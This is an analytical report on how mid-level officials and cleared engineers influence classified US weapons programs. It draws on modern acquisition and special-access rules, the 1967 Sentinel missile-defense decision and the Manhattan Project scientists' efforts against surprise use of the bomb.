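# How much mid-level officials shape decisions inside classified technology programs

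## Who mid-level officials are and how classified programs are run

Classified technology programs are government projects, mostly for the military and intelligence agencies, whose design, purpose or existence is secret. In the United States, presidents and cabinet officers order them. Several levels below, engineers, program managers, colonels, Navy captains, career civil servants and managers at weapons laboratories design and test the programs, estimate their costs and report on them. Political scientists have long disagreed about how much these people change what a program does. The question now also matters for artificial intelligence, because a government that built or directed the most capable AI systems would probably do part of the work in secret, with engineers who hold security clearances.

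Suppose an engineer working for a contractor on a secret weapon finds that a fire could defeat one of its safety switches. The president wants the weapon in service within a year, and a new switch would take eight months to design and test. She can tell her manager, write a memo, ask for another test, withhold her signature if the procedure requires one, or look for someone outside the program who will listen. Whether any of this changes the weapon depends on her rank, who has approval authority, and who may lawfully hear her concerns.

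### From the president to the bench

| Level | Typical offices | What they usually decide |
|---|---|---|
| Political leadership | President; secretary and deputy secretary of defense; under secretaries and assistant secretaries; service secretaries | Whether to start, fund, deploy or cancel |
| Top of the career ranks | Generals and admirals; senior career executives; heads of acquisition portfolios | Whether a program enters its next phase; trades between programs |
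| Program management | Program managers, often colonels, Navy captains or civilians of similar grade | Cost, schedule and performance within one program |
| Laboratory and contractor management | Laboratory directors, department heads, chief engineers | Designs, test plans, which problems go to the government |
| Bench | Engineers, scientists, testers, cost analysts | Calculations, tests, first reports of a fault |

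Most weapons programs have a short formal reporting line. Under the U.S. Code, a program manager reports to a portfolio acquisition executive, who leads a group of related programs and reports to the acquisition chief of the military service. Secretary Pete Hegseth announced these portfolio posts in November 2025 to replace the program executive offices, as Lopez (2026) reported in *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*. A few of the largest programs have a different reporting line. General Dale White supervises the B-21 bomber, the F-47 fighter and the Sentinel missile. According to Breaking Defense (2026), he reports directly to the deputy secretary of defense and holds milestone decision authority over these programs, which is the power to let a program pass from one phase to the next.

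In this report, a mid-level official is a civil servant, military officer or laboratory manager who runs or oversees part of a program but ranks below the political leadership. The lowest-ranking are department heads and lead engineers who direct people or a budget. Engineers who direct neither are cleared technical staff, though the two groups overlap and a manager usually passes on a bench engineer's findings.

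The upper boundary of the mid-level group is harder to draw. The Navy's first three interim portfolio executives were a vice admiral and two civilians, according to the U.S. Navy. The vice admiral barely counts as mid-level because he carries out programs that appointees chose, though the term would not ordinarily include someone of his rank. White, whom the Senate confirmed and who answers to the deputy secretary, is better counted among the leadership when judging who made a decision. Laboratory directors vary, since only some can telephone a cabinet officer. An officer or director of this rank who takes up a subordinate's proposal and protects it is acting as a sponsor, and his influence should not be counted as the subordinate's.

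Rank also affects how much a person can risk, and the rules governing that risk changed in 2026. In June, President Trump moved about 8,000 career employees into a class of at-will jobs through the White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*. FEDagent's *Federal Workforce Shift Begins as 8,000 Positions Move into Schedule Policy/Career* reports that roughly 97 percent of the positions are at or above GS-15, the top grade of the general civil service pay scale. According to Global Government Forum's *Thousands of US federal employees moved to new employment terms*, these employees can no longer contest a dismissal before the Merit Systems Protection Board, and their own agency investigates their whistleblower complaints instead of the independent Office of Special Counsel. One reason the Office of Personnel Management (2026) gave for the change was the need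 to remove people who intentionally subvert presidential directives. It also told agencies to write internal policies against prohibited personnel practices.

Program manager is among the most common titles on the list, according to FEDmanager's *Schedule Policy/Career Takes Effect as Agencies Begin 8,000 Employee Conversions*. The Partnership for Public Service counted 1,608 Defense Department positions, about a third of the total. Neither source shows how many of these people work on secret weapons. The order doesn't cover uniformed officers or contractors' employees, so the engineer with the faulty switch keeps whatever protection she had, but a senior civilian who backs her may have lost some.

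### Clearances, compartments and special access

A Secret or Top Secret clearance, granted after a background investigation, makes a person eligible to see material at that level but does not entitle them to see all of it. Officials also ask whether the person needs the information for the job. In sensitive work they practice compartmentation, dividing the work so that each person learns only what their job requires.

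The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) defines a special access program as a system of safeguards and access rules beyond those that normally apply to information at the same classification level. The department permits one when a statute requires it, or when the threat to particular information is exceptional and ordinary protection is not enough. It arranges the programs in tiers, with broad "umbrellas" at the top and compartments and sub-compartments below.

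To join a special access program, a candidate must be nominated by someone already in it, who vouches that the candidate has a need to know and will contribute. The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) lists the other conditions: the right clearance, a current investigation or continuous vetting, being subject to random polygraph tests, and a signed non-disclosure agreement. A designated official then approves or refuses the candidate. For the more tightly held programs, which the department calls Strategic Enabler programs, that official can be the program manager.

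This arrangement can hinder a safety warning. Suppose the engineer wants a fire specialist at another laboratory to check her numbers. The specialist cannot see them without access, and the person who rules on access may be the manager whose schedule the check would disrupt. The instruction doesn't allow anyone to refuse access in order to hide a problem, but "need to know" is a judgment that few people are in a position to question. The director of the department's Special Access Program Central Office can normally approve access to any of the department's programs, so the engineer might get around an unwilling manager if she could reach him.

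The Defense Department's own leaders have thought some of the restrictions too tight. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed a policy that discourages special access status for space programs, and John Plumb, the assistant secretary for space, said such status would need a technical rationale, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD ‘completely rewrites’ classification policy for secret space programs* (2024). Their stated aim was to share more with allies and other parts of government, not to let engineers check each other's work.

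### Who runs, sees, funds and stops a secret program

In a classified program, the program office, a government team under a program manager, directs the contractors and reports upward on cost, schedule and performance. The engineers, cost estimators and developmental testers who serve a portfolio now come under the authority of the portfolio's executive. Under the U.S. Code, they may not also report to a second boss unless the service secretary authorizes it in writing. Lopez reported that White has presented the reform as giving the contracting officer and the engineer a voice in solving the operational problem. It may do that, but it also removes the other superior to whom a tester could have taken an unwelcome result.

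These offices are under pressure to move quickly. In its *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, the Department of War (the Defense Department's newer name for itself) tells buyers to favor equipment that arrives sooner even if it does not meet every requirement, and it wants program managers to be free to trade off requirements. Some safety margins are requirements, so a manager with that freedom could accept a delay for a better switch or accept the old switch to stay on schedule. Two offices outside the portfolio provide some check. The Pentagon's cost assessment director gives independent advice on what secret programs cost, and its director of operational testing chooses which secret acquisition programs his office will oversee.

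How long managers stay in the job also matters. Critics have long complained that program managers rotate out after two or three years, before a major program is finished, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Defense Department Draft Memo Reveals Major Restructuring of Military Weapons Procurement*. In a November 2025 memorandum, Hegseth directed terms of at least four years, as the law firm Wiley reported in *Secretary Hegseth Issues Directives to Transform Acquisition Process and Defense Industrial Base*. Two managers serving four years each would still leave before a ten-year safety fix was finished.

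Because Congress funds these programs, some of its members must be told about them. The U.S. Code's *Special access programs* requires the secretary of defense to report every year to the armed services and appropriations committees, with a short description of each program, its milestones, its past costs and cost estimates for several years ahead. No new program may start until the committees have had 30 days' notice. The nuclear weapons agency has a parallel rule in the U.S. Code, but its administrator may waive the waiting period. Other departments submit their own yearly reports under the U.S. Code's *Reports relating to certain special access programs and similar programs*.

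In Congress, members of the defense committees and a few professional staff may see the classified programs in their field, but members' personal staff may not. Auditors from the Government Accountability Office get access project by project. The secretary can designate a program as "waived" if normal reporting would harm national security. Access is then limited to each committee's chair, its senior minority member, the staff directors and one security manager.

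Department of Defense policy requires a contractor's employee to get the central office director's approval before giving program material to any of these people. Government employees must give notice. But *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures*, a section of the U.S. Code, bars the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence from limiting the defense committees' access to classified programs within the committees' jurisdiction. Another provision, near the yearly-report rule, requires certain secrecy agreements to allow disclosures to Congress. The engineer therefore has allies in principle, but a department official controls much of the access to them.

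The political leadership can cancel a program, and Congress can refuse to fund it. A portfolio executive may end development of a capability that has serious technical faults, cost growth or delays. The engineer has no comparable power. When the department's special access committees send a recommendation to the deputy secretary, they must attach the views of members who disagreed. But those members are senior officials and the heads of special access offices, and they deal with the secrecy itself, such as whether to create a program and whom to share it with, so a technical fault like a bad switch would not normally come before them.

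### Five ways to shape a decision

Researchers often analyze the relationship between politicians and officials as a principal-agent problem. A politician, the principal, delegates a task to an official, the agent, and cannot observe everything the agent does or knows. *Bureaucratic Politics* (Brierley, Lowande and colleagues, 2023), a review of two decades of research, identifies this hidden action and hidden information as the sources of trouble. It also cites work by Spenkuch and others that associates political mismatch between procurement officers and their superiors with cost overruns. That correlation comes from federal contracting in general, but it suggests that officials at this level affect results. Compartmentation should widen the information gap between principal and agent, since fewer outsiders can check what the agent reports.

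An engineer or mid-level official can use the gap, or try to close it, in five ways.

- Put a matter on the agenda. The engineer's memo does this if it obliges someone with authority to respond. It helps to know the regular procedure that fixes who takes part in a decision and when, which the political scientist Graham Allison called an action channel.
- Design the options. If the program manager offers the deputy secretary "field now" or "delay eight months", the date will probably win. A third option, to field a few weapons under restrictions while the laboratory builds the new switch, may produce another answer.
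- Control the information that goes up. Staff choose which test results reach the summary, how large an estimate of risk looks, and whether a doubt survives the next draft.
- Give or withhold sign-off. Before combatant commanders can plan with a capability from a special access program, for example, the sponsoring component's lawyers must supply a written legal review that includes a review of the weapon, under the Department of Defense instruction.
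- Carry the order out loosely or strictly. A manager told to "address" the switch can order a redesign or add a line to the handling manual. Staff can likewise drag out an order they dislike.

These five means of influence vary in strength. Withholding a sign-off can stall a program until someone overrules the refusal, which takes time and leaves a record. A memo or a new option works only if a superior takes it up. Control of information is the most ambiguous, because a manager who can take a hazard report to the secretary can also keep it from her.

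### How to tell whether staff made a difference

Four questions apply to every case: what the staff wanted, what would probably have happened without them, how long it took, and who made the final decision.

It is harder to show that staff changed a decision. Staff who ask for what the president already intends will get it, so their success isn't evidence of influence. Good evidence would be a decision that leaders reversed after staff intervened, or a similar program that went ahead when nobody objected. Often the record has neither, and the answer remains a reasoned guess. The known cases are also a skewed sample. Brierley and colleagues point out that governments restrict researchers' access to data even on ordinary agencies. Secret programs become known because someone declassified, investigated or leaked them, which favors dramatic disputes over problems that were fixed quietly and warnings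 that were locked away and ignored. Counting how often staff prevailed in the known cases would therefore not give their overall success rate.

The test includes time because the hazard remains while people argue about it. It includes who made the final decision because that shows whether the staff could act alone or had to persuade someone. Suppose the weapon enters service on the president's date, and four years later the deputy secretary orders the new switch after reading a review that the engineer's department head had pressed for. The staff got the design they wanted, and if no one else had noticed the fault, they probably deserve most of the credit. But they did not move the deployment date, crews lived with the old switch for four years, and an appointee who could have said no made the decision.

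## What bureaucratic politics research claims: the 1967 missile defense decision

On September 18, 1967, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara told a meeting of news editors in San Francisco that a missile defense against the Soviet Union would be futile, because the Soviets would build enough extra missiles to overwhelm it. Later in the speech, he announced that the United States would build a smaller missile defense against China. Morton Halperin, then a deputy assistant secretary of defense, made this decision the main case in his research on how officials shape what governments do. His work and Graham Allison's study of the Cuban missile crisis are the founding texts of research on bureaucratic politics.

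### Allison's three models

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy responded with a naval blockade. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1969) explained the blockade three times, using a different model of government each time. Allison expanded the article into a book, *Essence of Decision*, in 1971.

| Model | What a government action is | Assumptions | What an analyst should expect |
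|---|---|---|---|
| I, rational actor | A choice | One decision maker with consistent goals compares the options | The government takes the option that best serves its goals |
| II, organizational process | The output of organizations | Several organizations follow their own routines and know only part of the picture | This year's behavior resembles last year's, and leaders choose among options that organizations have already prepared |
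| III, governmental politics | The result of bargaining | Several officials want different things and have unequal power | The outcome depends on who takes part and how skillfully, and may be nobody's first choice |

The Air Force's part in the crisis shows why Allison wanted more than Model I. Kennedy's advisers were considering a small strike on about 40 known missile sites. *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (Krasner, 1972) reports that the Air Force already had a plan for a much larger attack to accompany an invasion, and that for most of a week it talked about some 500 sorties. An analyst using Model I would look for a strategic reason for the larger number, while one using Model II would trace it to the existing plan.

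Action channels matter most in Model III, because they give some players an advantage over others. An official who drafts the first paper for the president has more influence than one of equal rank who receives it for comment the day before the meeting.

### Halperin on interests, maneuvers and execution

Halperin studied issues that rise through the departments until a president has to decide them. In his account, officials judge the national interest partly by what their own organization needs. A military service wants money, good morale and control over its own work, and it wants to keep the missions its members think it exists to perform. The Army and the Air Force competed for the missile defense mission in the 1950s, the Army with a project called Nike-Zeus and the Air Force with one called Wizard.

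Officials try to get the decision they want by choosing whom to involve, which arguments to use and whether to seek help from Congress. Presidents tend to decide no more than they must, a point for which Halperin cited Warner Schilling's study of the hydrogen bomb. Halperin also studied what happens after a president gives an order, which most scholars did not. The order may not be carried out as intended, because subordinates may not know exactly what the president wants, may lack the means to do it, or may disagree and resist.

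Halperin took part in the events he described. In his 1972 paper on the antiballistic missile (ABM), *The Decision to Deploy the ABM*, he acknowledged that some of his statements about other officials' positions were guesses. He wrote that a study by Edward Jayne, based largely on interviews, confirmed many of them, but added that Jayne had interviewed him, so the confirmation is not fully independent. Declassified documents now support much of the sequence of events.

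### What Johnson decided

By late 1966 the Army had been trying to put a missile defense into production for eight years. President Eisenhower had refused to deploy Nike-Zeus before more testing, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had backed him with one dissent. Nike-Zeus had slow interceptors and radars that turned mechanically, so a large attack could swamp it. Engineers replaced it with Nike-X, which had electronically steered radars and a fast, short-range interceptor called Sprint. Sprint could launch after the atmosphere had separated light decoys from real warheads, but a battery covered a radius of only about 25 miles, so planners using Sprint alone would have had to choose which cities to defend.

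In 1965 the Pentagon began developing a second interceptor, Spartan, with a range of more than 400 nautical miles. McNamara explained in the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* that about a dozen well-placed Spartan batteries could give some protection to the whole country. The later compromise depended on Spartan, because without it there was no thin national defense to offer the president.

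The Joint Chiefs wanted Spartan coverage of the continental United States plus local defense of 25 cities against a limited Soviet attack. In his memorandum, McNamara listed five possible purposes for a missile defense and rejected one, protecting cities from a heavy Soviet attack. He thought a limited system might be worth roughly $4 billion for the other four: stopping a Chinese attack, protecting American Minuteman missiles, guarding against accidental launches and discouraging nuclear blackmail. He estimated that the system could keep American deaths below two million if China had 75 missiles, and perhaps prevent any deaths if China had no more than 25.

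Johnson discussed missile defense on January 4, 1967, with McNamara, the Chiefs, his current science adviser, three former science advisers and three past or present heads of Pentagon research, according to the White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967). The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had little part in the matter, although it fell within the agency's responsibilities. Herbert Scoville, one of its assistant directors, said it took no part in any senior discussion leading up to McNamara's speech. Halperin attributed its small role to the rules governing who took part. The agency shared many of McNamara's concerns, but the action channel, the established process for making the decision, gave it no useful place to express them.

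That month Johnson asked Congress for about $375 million for production but delayed deployment while he sought arms talks with the Soviet Union. On August 2, Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security assistant, reported that McNamara had drafted a speech announcing a thin system against China. Rostow's *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* (1967) described the system as McNamara's recommendation, still subject to Johnson's approval. The memorandum makes it very unlikely that, as some reporters later speculated, someone overruled McNamara at the last minute and turned a speech against missile defense into an announcement of the system. Johnson also vetted the speech himself, according to the State Department's summary of its published documents.

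Model I explains part of this. The administration judged a defense against the Soviet Union useless and one against China affordable, so it bought the second. But officials generally thought a Chinese nuclear attack would be suicidal, and Rostow told Johnson that Chinese caution gave no reason for panic. The model also doesn't explain why senior officials publicly disagreed about what they were building. McNamara said the system was for defense against China, while the Joint Chiefs and Senator Richard Russell, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, called it the start of a large anti-Soviet system. Halperin and Priscilla Clapp noted in *The ABM Puzzle* (2006), the first chapter of the second edition of Halperin's book, that Johnson said nothing.

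Under Model II, the decision looks like the adaptation of an existing program. The Army and its contractors had spent a decade developing interceptors and radars to defend against Soviet missiles, and the administration adapted them for defense against Chinese ones. Model II explains only part of the timing. The system was still in development, and in August McNamara thought it made no sense to place the first production orders before December. But in January Johnson had given the hope of arms talks as his reason for waiting, which had nothing to do with the Army's routines.

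Model III better explains the timing and the odd speech. The Chiefs and their allies in Congress wanted deployment, but McNamara, the defense secretary, had told Johnson it was wrong even if Congress might "crucify" him for saying so. A small system gave the Chiefs a start, and the speech let McNamara argue against anything bigger. This reading relies on inference about Johnson's motives, but it fits his delay in January and his silence in the autumn.

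Johnson therefore decided whether to deploy, when to announce the decision and what public reason to give. McNamara, who had resisted deployment for years, got the smallest version of the system.

### Who chose the sites

The speech and Johnson's approval left open where the missiles would go. On November 15, 1967, the Army named the first ten areas it would survey for the new system, Sentinel. Eight were near large cities, among them Boston, Chicago, New York and Seattle. In their chapter *Stopping Sentinel*, the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel write that the Spartan missile's range made sites near cities unnecessary for the system's announced purpose. They argue that the only reason to build there was to keep open the possibility of the large population defense against Soviet missiles that McNamara had rejected.

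Primack and von Hippel identified John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, and his deputy Daniel Fink as the people responsible. McNamara was preoccupied with Vietnam and about to leave office, which left control of the deployment largely to Foster and Deputy Secretary Paul Nitze. Foster, Nitze, and the Chiefs all favored keeping the option of a larger system.

The chapter is sympathetic to Sentinel's opponents, and Foster denied that the sites were unnecessary. At a public briefing near Chicago in December 1968, he and Sentinel's manager, Lieutenant General Alfred Starbird, said the base had to be close to the city to protect it from China. But Foster also said at the briefing that Sentinel might "thicken" into a defense against Soviet missiles as technology developed. Fink later said that sites farther from the cities would have been reasonable, and that he would never have let the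 city sites go ahead had he foreseen the reaction. His remark is good evidence that his office could have chosen different sites.

The Army's official plan allowed it to expand the system by adding 208 Sprint missiles near Minuteman bases, according to *Sentinel System*, a history of the program. City sites created a second option for expansion, one that McNamara had publicly argued against. To that extent, implementation kept a larger system possible.

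It is harder to say whether this went against Johnson's wishes. In the speech that Johnson vetted, McNamara had warned of pressure to expand the system, and Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff wrote that opponents would see it as "a foot in the door." Johnson knew of the danger and left the system's purpose vague, which may have been useful to him because Sentinel's supporters could keep hoping for more. Foster and Nitze used freedom that Johnson had given them, though he may not have thought about sites at all.

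The option lasted about sixteen months. Residents objected to nuclear warheads near their homes, and the Army had to move the sites it had proposed near Seattle and Chicago. In March 1969, President Nixon replaced Sentinel with a system intended mainly to defend missile bases.

### Krasner and Art on the power of presidents

Stephen Krasner argued that Allison and others greatly understated presidents' power. Presidents choose most of the important players, who tend to share their views and can be dismissed when they do not. They also shape action channels, and Krasner wrote that the most important of these is "the President's ear." Kennedy relied on his brother Robert, the attorney general, during the Cuban missile crisis, although that office gave him no official claim to a role. Kennedy also made the most important choice before his advisers began comparing a blockade with an air strike,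 because he ruled out relying on diplomacy alone from the start. Krasner thought that organizations set policy only where a president does not pay attention, and that what a president pays attention to depends on his own values.

Defenders can concede much of this about Cuba. Hoyt (2000), in *Bureaucratic Politics and the Foreign Policy Process*, argued that Model III applies only when a group makes the decision, its members disagree and no single person can settle the matter. Kennedy could settle it, so Allison had picked a poor case. The 1967 decision fits these conditions better, but not perfectly, because Johnson could have said no, as Eisenhower had, though it would have meant a fight with the Chiefs and Congress.

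Krasner also objected on moral grounds that voters can hold leaders responsible only if leaders control the government. If Vietnam was the work of a bureaucratic machine, as some of Kennedy's former associates implied, it makes no sense to vote anyone out over it. He thought the theory appealed to politicians because they would rather seem ineffectual than evil.

The same reasoning counts against influence by unelected staff, whatever their aims. If Foster and Fink chose city sites to preserve a defense that the administration had publicly ruled out, voters got a policy that no elected official had openly chosen. An engineer who quietly slowed a weapon she thought dangerous would be open to the same criticism. The Office of Personnel Management used a version of this argument in 2026 to justify making senior career employees easier to dismiss.

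Officials can influence a program in ways that increase a leader's control. An engineer who truthfully reports a fault gives the president more power over the program, because the president can then decide whether to accept the fault. Congress is elected too, so an official who insists on an independent test or review that Congress has required by law is carrying out a democratic decision. Neither argument justifies an official who delays a lawful order while pretending to obey it. A bureaucratic explanation also need not excuse leaders. According to the Sentinel record, Johnson approved the speech and left its purpose unclear, and he is responsible for both.

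Robert Art (1973) put more weight on presidents' views and domestic politics. He argued that a president's inner circle is unlikely to oppose him much, because he picks people who think as he does. Sentinel gives Art's view some support, since Johnson was preparing for an election in which Republicans could accuse him of leaving the country undefended. In *Rationalizing ABM in the 1960s*, Noble (2001) compared four explanations, including national interest and bureaucratic politics, for the official reasons Johnson and Nixon gave for their systems. Noble concluded that each president's domestic political needs determined those reasons.

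Halperin had not ignored domestic politics, since the subtitle of his 1972 article refers to "Bureaucratic and Domestic Politics." The two are also hard to separate in this case. Congressional pressure on Johnson was serious partly because the Joint Chiefs favored deployment and could tell the committees so. Art's account explains well why Johnson wanted some kind of system before the election, but it does not explain the choice of sites well, because a president thinking about voters would hardly have put nuclear warheads in their suburbs.

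### Whether the models predict anything

In *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992), Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond accepted Allison's aim but argued that it is often hard to tell what his models assume, that many of his hypotheses do not follow from the assumptions, and that several key propositions in Model II are wrong on logical grounds alone. They thought Model I was too simple because it leaves out uncertainty about what other states can and will do, and that Model III was in some ways too complicated to test.

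Bendor and Hammond sorted models of policymaking by four features: how many people decide, whether those people share goals, how rational they are and how much they know. Allison's Models II and III can fall into the same category, with many decision makers who have conflicting goals, limited rationality and incomplete information. Allison and Halperin merged the two models in 1972, which Bendor and Hammond thought was probably a step in the wrong direction.

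An analyst could use Model II to explain Sentinel's city sites, arguing that planners reused a layout from the old city-defense program, or Model III, arguing that Foster and Nitze wanted a bigger system and arranged the sites to suit it. Both explanations fit the map. The overlap matters because the remedies differ. A clearer instruction might correct a routine, but a determined official could work around it. Foster's public statements favor Model III, but the choice between the models depends on that kind of testimony because neither model can settle it.

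In the second edition of *Essence of Decision*, Allison and Zelikow (1999) accepted some of the criticism. They said new evidence had shown that several of the original explanations of the missile crisis were wrong, and that critics had helped them revise the models materially. Model I now drew on game theory and psychology. Model II gave more attention to how organizations create capabilities before they limit them, which fits the history of Spartan. Model III said more about the skill of individual players and the problem of controlling agents. The models kept their basic structure, however, and Hoyt considered the changes to the account of bureaucratic politics minor. Broadening the models also does not answer the complaint that the predictions do not follow from them.

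David Welch asked in 1992 whether an official's post predicts his policy position, an idea usually phrased as "where you stand depends upon where you sit." If it were reliable, an outsider could predict a dispute from an organization chart. In the Cuban missile crisis the military did favor force, but McNamara, who ran the Defense Department, first argued for diplomacy. During 1966 and 1967 he also pressed for diplomacy in Vietnam, while the secretary of state defended the military's position.

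Officials' positions on Sentinel only partly matched their posts. As expected, the Army wanted its system and the arms control agency worried about an arms race. But McNamara and his own deputy, Nitze, disagreed about a larger system, and the Joint Chiefs opposed early deployment under Eisenhower but supported it under Johnson. Different officers were serving as Joint Chiefs by then, but better technology and a Soviet system around Moscow could also explain the change.

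Allison and Zelikow replied that a post strongly influences the position a person takes but does not determine it, and that national, domestic political and personal interests also play a part. This claim is more believable but harder to disprove, because almost any position can be traced to one of those interests. Hoyt reported that rigorous studies had found no link between officials' roles and their policy positions, though later statistical studies of officials test the question more broadly.

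### What follows for people lower down

Both founding works are mostly about senior people. The main figures in Allison's study advised Kennedy in person. Halperin and Clapp used "bureaucracy" to cover political appointees, career officials and military officers together, and said most of their conclusions applied equally to all three. A finding that the bureaucracy shaped Sentinel is therefore little evidence about the influence of engineers or colonels. Nitze and Foster were senior appointees. Fink, one step below Foster, comes closest to being a mid-level official in the siting dispute, and he was working with his superior.

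It is still reasonable to infer that technical work can give leaders new choices or temporarily remove existing ones. Spartan made a thin national defense possible, though its engineers share the credit with the Pentagon leaders who ordered its development. In 1962 the Air Force classified the Soviet missiles as mobile, so its commander would not guarantee a small air strike. Kennedy chose the blockade before civilian experts found that the missiles were not mobile. Krasner doubted that this classification decided the matter, because Kennedy had other reasons for caution, but he accepted that a president short of time may have to take the options his organizations give him.

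Krasner also found Allison more convincing on how decisions are carried out than on how they are made. Allison suggested that the Navy did not promptly obey Kennedy's order to move the blockade closer to Cuba, even though the crisis took up nearly all of the president's time. A secret program has thousands of technical details that no president will ever consider, so even on Krasner's view staff can affect them. Staff have less influence once a question becomes important enough for the president to notice.

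Staff without a place in the action channel need another way to influence a decision. Sentinel's most effective technical critics included physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, who had no role in the program. They gave the story to newspapers and briefed local officials, and within weeks the Army dropped its sites in the western suburbs. At one briefing, a colonel refused for security reasons to say how far from Chicago the base could be. The physicists told reporters that anyone could work out the distance from Spartan's published range. In a special access program, the range would probably also be secret, and anyone cleared to know it could not lawfully give it to the press.

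## Manhattan Project scientists and the use of the atomic bomb, 1944–1945

The Manhattan Project, which some proposals for a government AI program take as their model, was the secret American effort to build the atomic bomb. It began in August 1942, and General Leslie Groves ran it for the Army. In 1944, physicists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, warned that a factory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was storing uranium in a way that could start an accidental chain reaction, and the factory changed its storage. In the summer of 1945, a group of project scientists in Chicago asked the government not to make a surprise atomic attack on Japan, but failed to persuade it.

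Scientists at both Los Alamos and Oak Ridge had to deal with compartmentation. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the official account of Los Alamos, describes a conflict over this practice, which was normal military procedure. The scientists thought they could not design a bomb unless they could talk freely inside the laboratory. At Oak Ridge, even the word "uranium" was secret. Bill Wilcox, a chemist at the Y-12 plant, had to call it "Tuballoy" under threat of imprisonment, according to the Nuclear Museum's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)* (2006).

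Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, joined the project because he feared a German bomb. He resigned as a matter of conscience in late 1944, when it was clear that Germany was not close to having one. By his own later account, he agreed not to tell his colleagues the real reason and let them think he was worried about his wife in Poland. His departure therefore could not persuade anyone else, and the work continued.

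### The Franck Report and the scientific panel

Secretary of War Henry Stimson set up the Interim Committee in May 1945, with President Truman's approval, to advise on atomic energy until a permanent body existed. Histories describe its job differently. The Nuclear Museum's *The Interim Committee* (2014) quotes an official function that begins with "temporary war controls and later publicity", whereas *The Manhattan Project*, a narrative history, lists recommending the proper wartime use of the weapon among its duties. Its members included James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, and Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the Navy. Four physicists advised the committee as a scientific panel: Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence, Arthur Compton and Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos.

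On June 1 the committee concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Compton, who also directed the Metallurgical Laboratory (Met Lab) in Chicago, briefed his staff there on its findings the next day. Seven of his scientists, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, formed their own committee and finished a report on June 11. They had little leverage because Los Alamos had taken over the design of the bomb two years earlier.

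Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued in *The Franck Report* that secrecy could not preserve an American monopoly. Other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw even. Only an international agreement could prevent an arms race, and a surprise attack on Japan would make other countries unwilling to trust the United States when it proposed such an agreement. They suggested first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. The United States might then use it against Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum. They thought that if no agreement was possible, even a demonstration might be a mistake, since waiting would lengthen the American lead.

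Franck took the report to Washington on June 12. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), one of Stimson's aides falsely told him that the secretary was out of town, so Franck gave it to an assistant. Compton attached a note complaining that the committee had overlooked the lives that using the bomb would probably save, but he also urged Stimson to study the report, according to *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr 2005). Historians do not know whether Stimson read it, but his special assistant, George Harrison, sent him a summary on June 26. There is no good evidence that the report reached Truman.

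The question had already gone through the official channel by June 26. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) answered it for the panel on June 16 in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*. They told the Interim Committee that their scientific colleagues disagreed, that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use." They ended by disclaiming any special competence in political and military problems, although their advice concerned one. The committee concurred on June 21, according to the Energy Department history published by its technical information office, OSTI.

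The scientists may have had some effect on the smaller question of whether to tell other countries about the bomb before using it. The panel wanted the government to tell Russia, France and China and to invite their suggestions for cooperation. Many scientists on both sides of the argument wanted Stalin, at least, to know. On June 21, the Interim Committee recommended that Truman inform Stalin at the coming Potsdam conference, though only by mentioning a new weapon. The committee had already been discussing the idea favorably, so it is hard to say how much the panel influenced the recommendation.

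### Szilard's petition

Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, had written the 1939 letter that Albert Einstein signed to urge American work on the bomb. In the spring of 1945 he brought Byrnes a memorandum against using the bomb, which Byrnes refused to share with Truman, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). The first version of his later petition, dated July 3 (Szilard, 1945, *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President*), drew 59 signatures. Szilard never submitted it and rewrote it in milder terms to attract more signers.

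In the final version of *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard left room for military use if Japan did refuse, but asked Truman to make that decision himself, in light of the moral responsibilities involved.

The July 17 copy of the petition lists Szilard and 69 others at the Met Lab, from an assistant director to research assistants and a technician. Burr counts about 68 signers, and the Nuclear Museum reports another 67 signatures from Oak Ridge. Of the seven members of Franck's committee, only Szilard and J. J. Nickson are on the July 17 list.

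Compartmentation limited how many people signed Szilard's petition against using the bomb. Many Manhattan Project workers did not know they were making a bomb, so Szilard could not ask them to oppose its use. At Oak Ridge the petition spread quickly until military authorities stopped it, arguing that it implied the project had a usable weapon. At Los Alamos, Edward Teller meant to collect signatures, but Oppenheimer told him that scientists had no business applying political pressure of that kind. Oppenheimer himself had given political advice a few weeks earlier, at the Interim Committee's request.

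Groves insisted that the petition go up the chain of command. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves did not forward it to Stimson's office until August, and an assistant filed it there as secret. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before Hiroshima.

Even if the petition had reached Truman promptly, it might have changed little. The Allies issued surrender terms from Potsdam on July 26, and Japan did not accept them. Truman could have replied that he had met the petition's first condition. Szilard could have answered that the terms were vague, since they omitted the draft's promise to keep the emperor.

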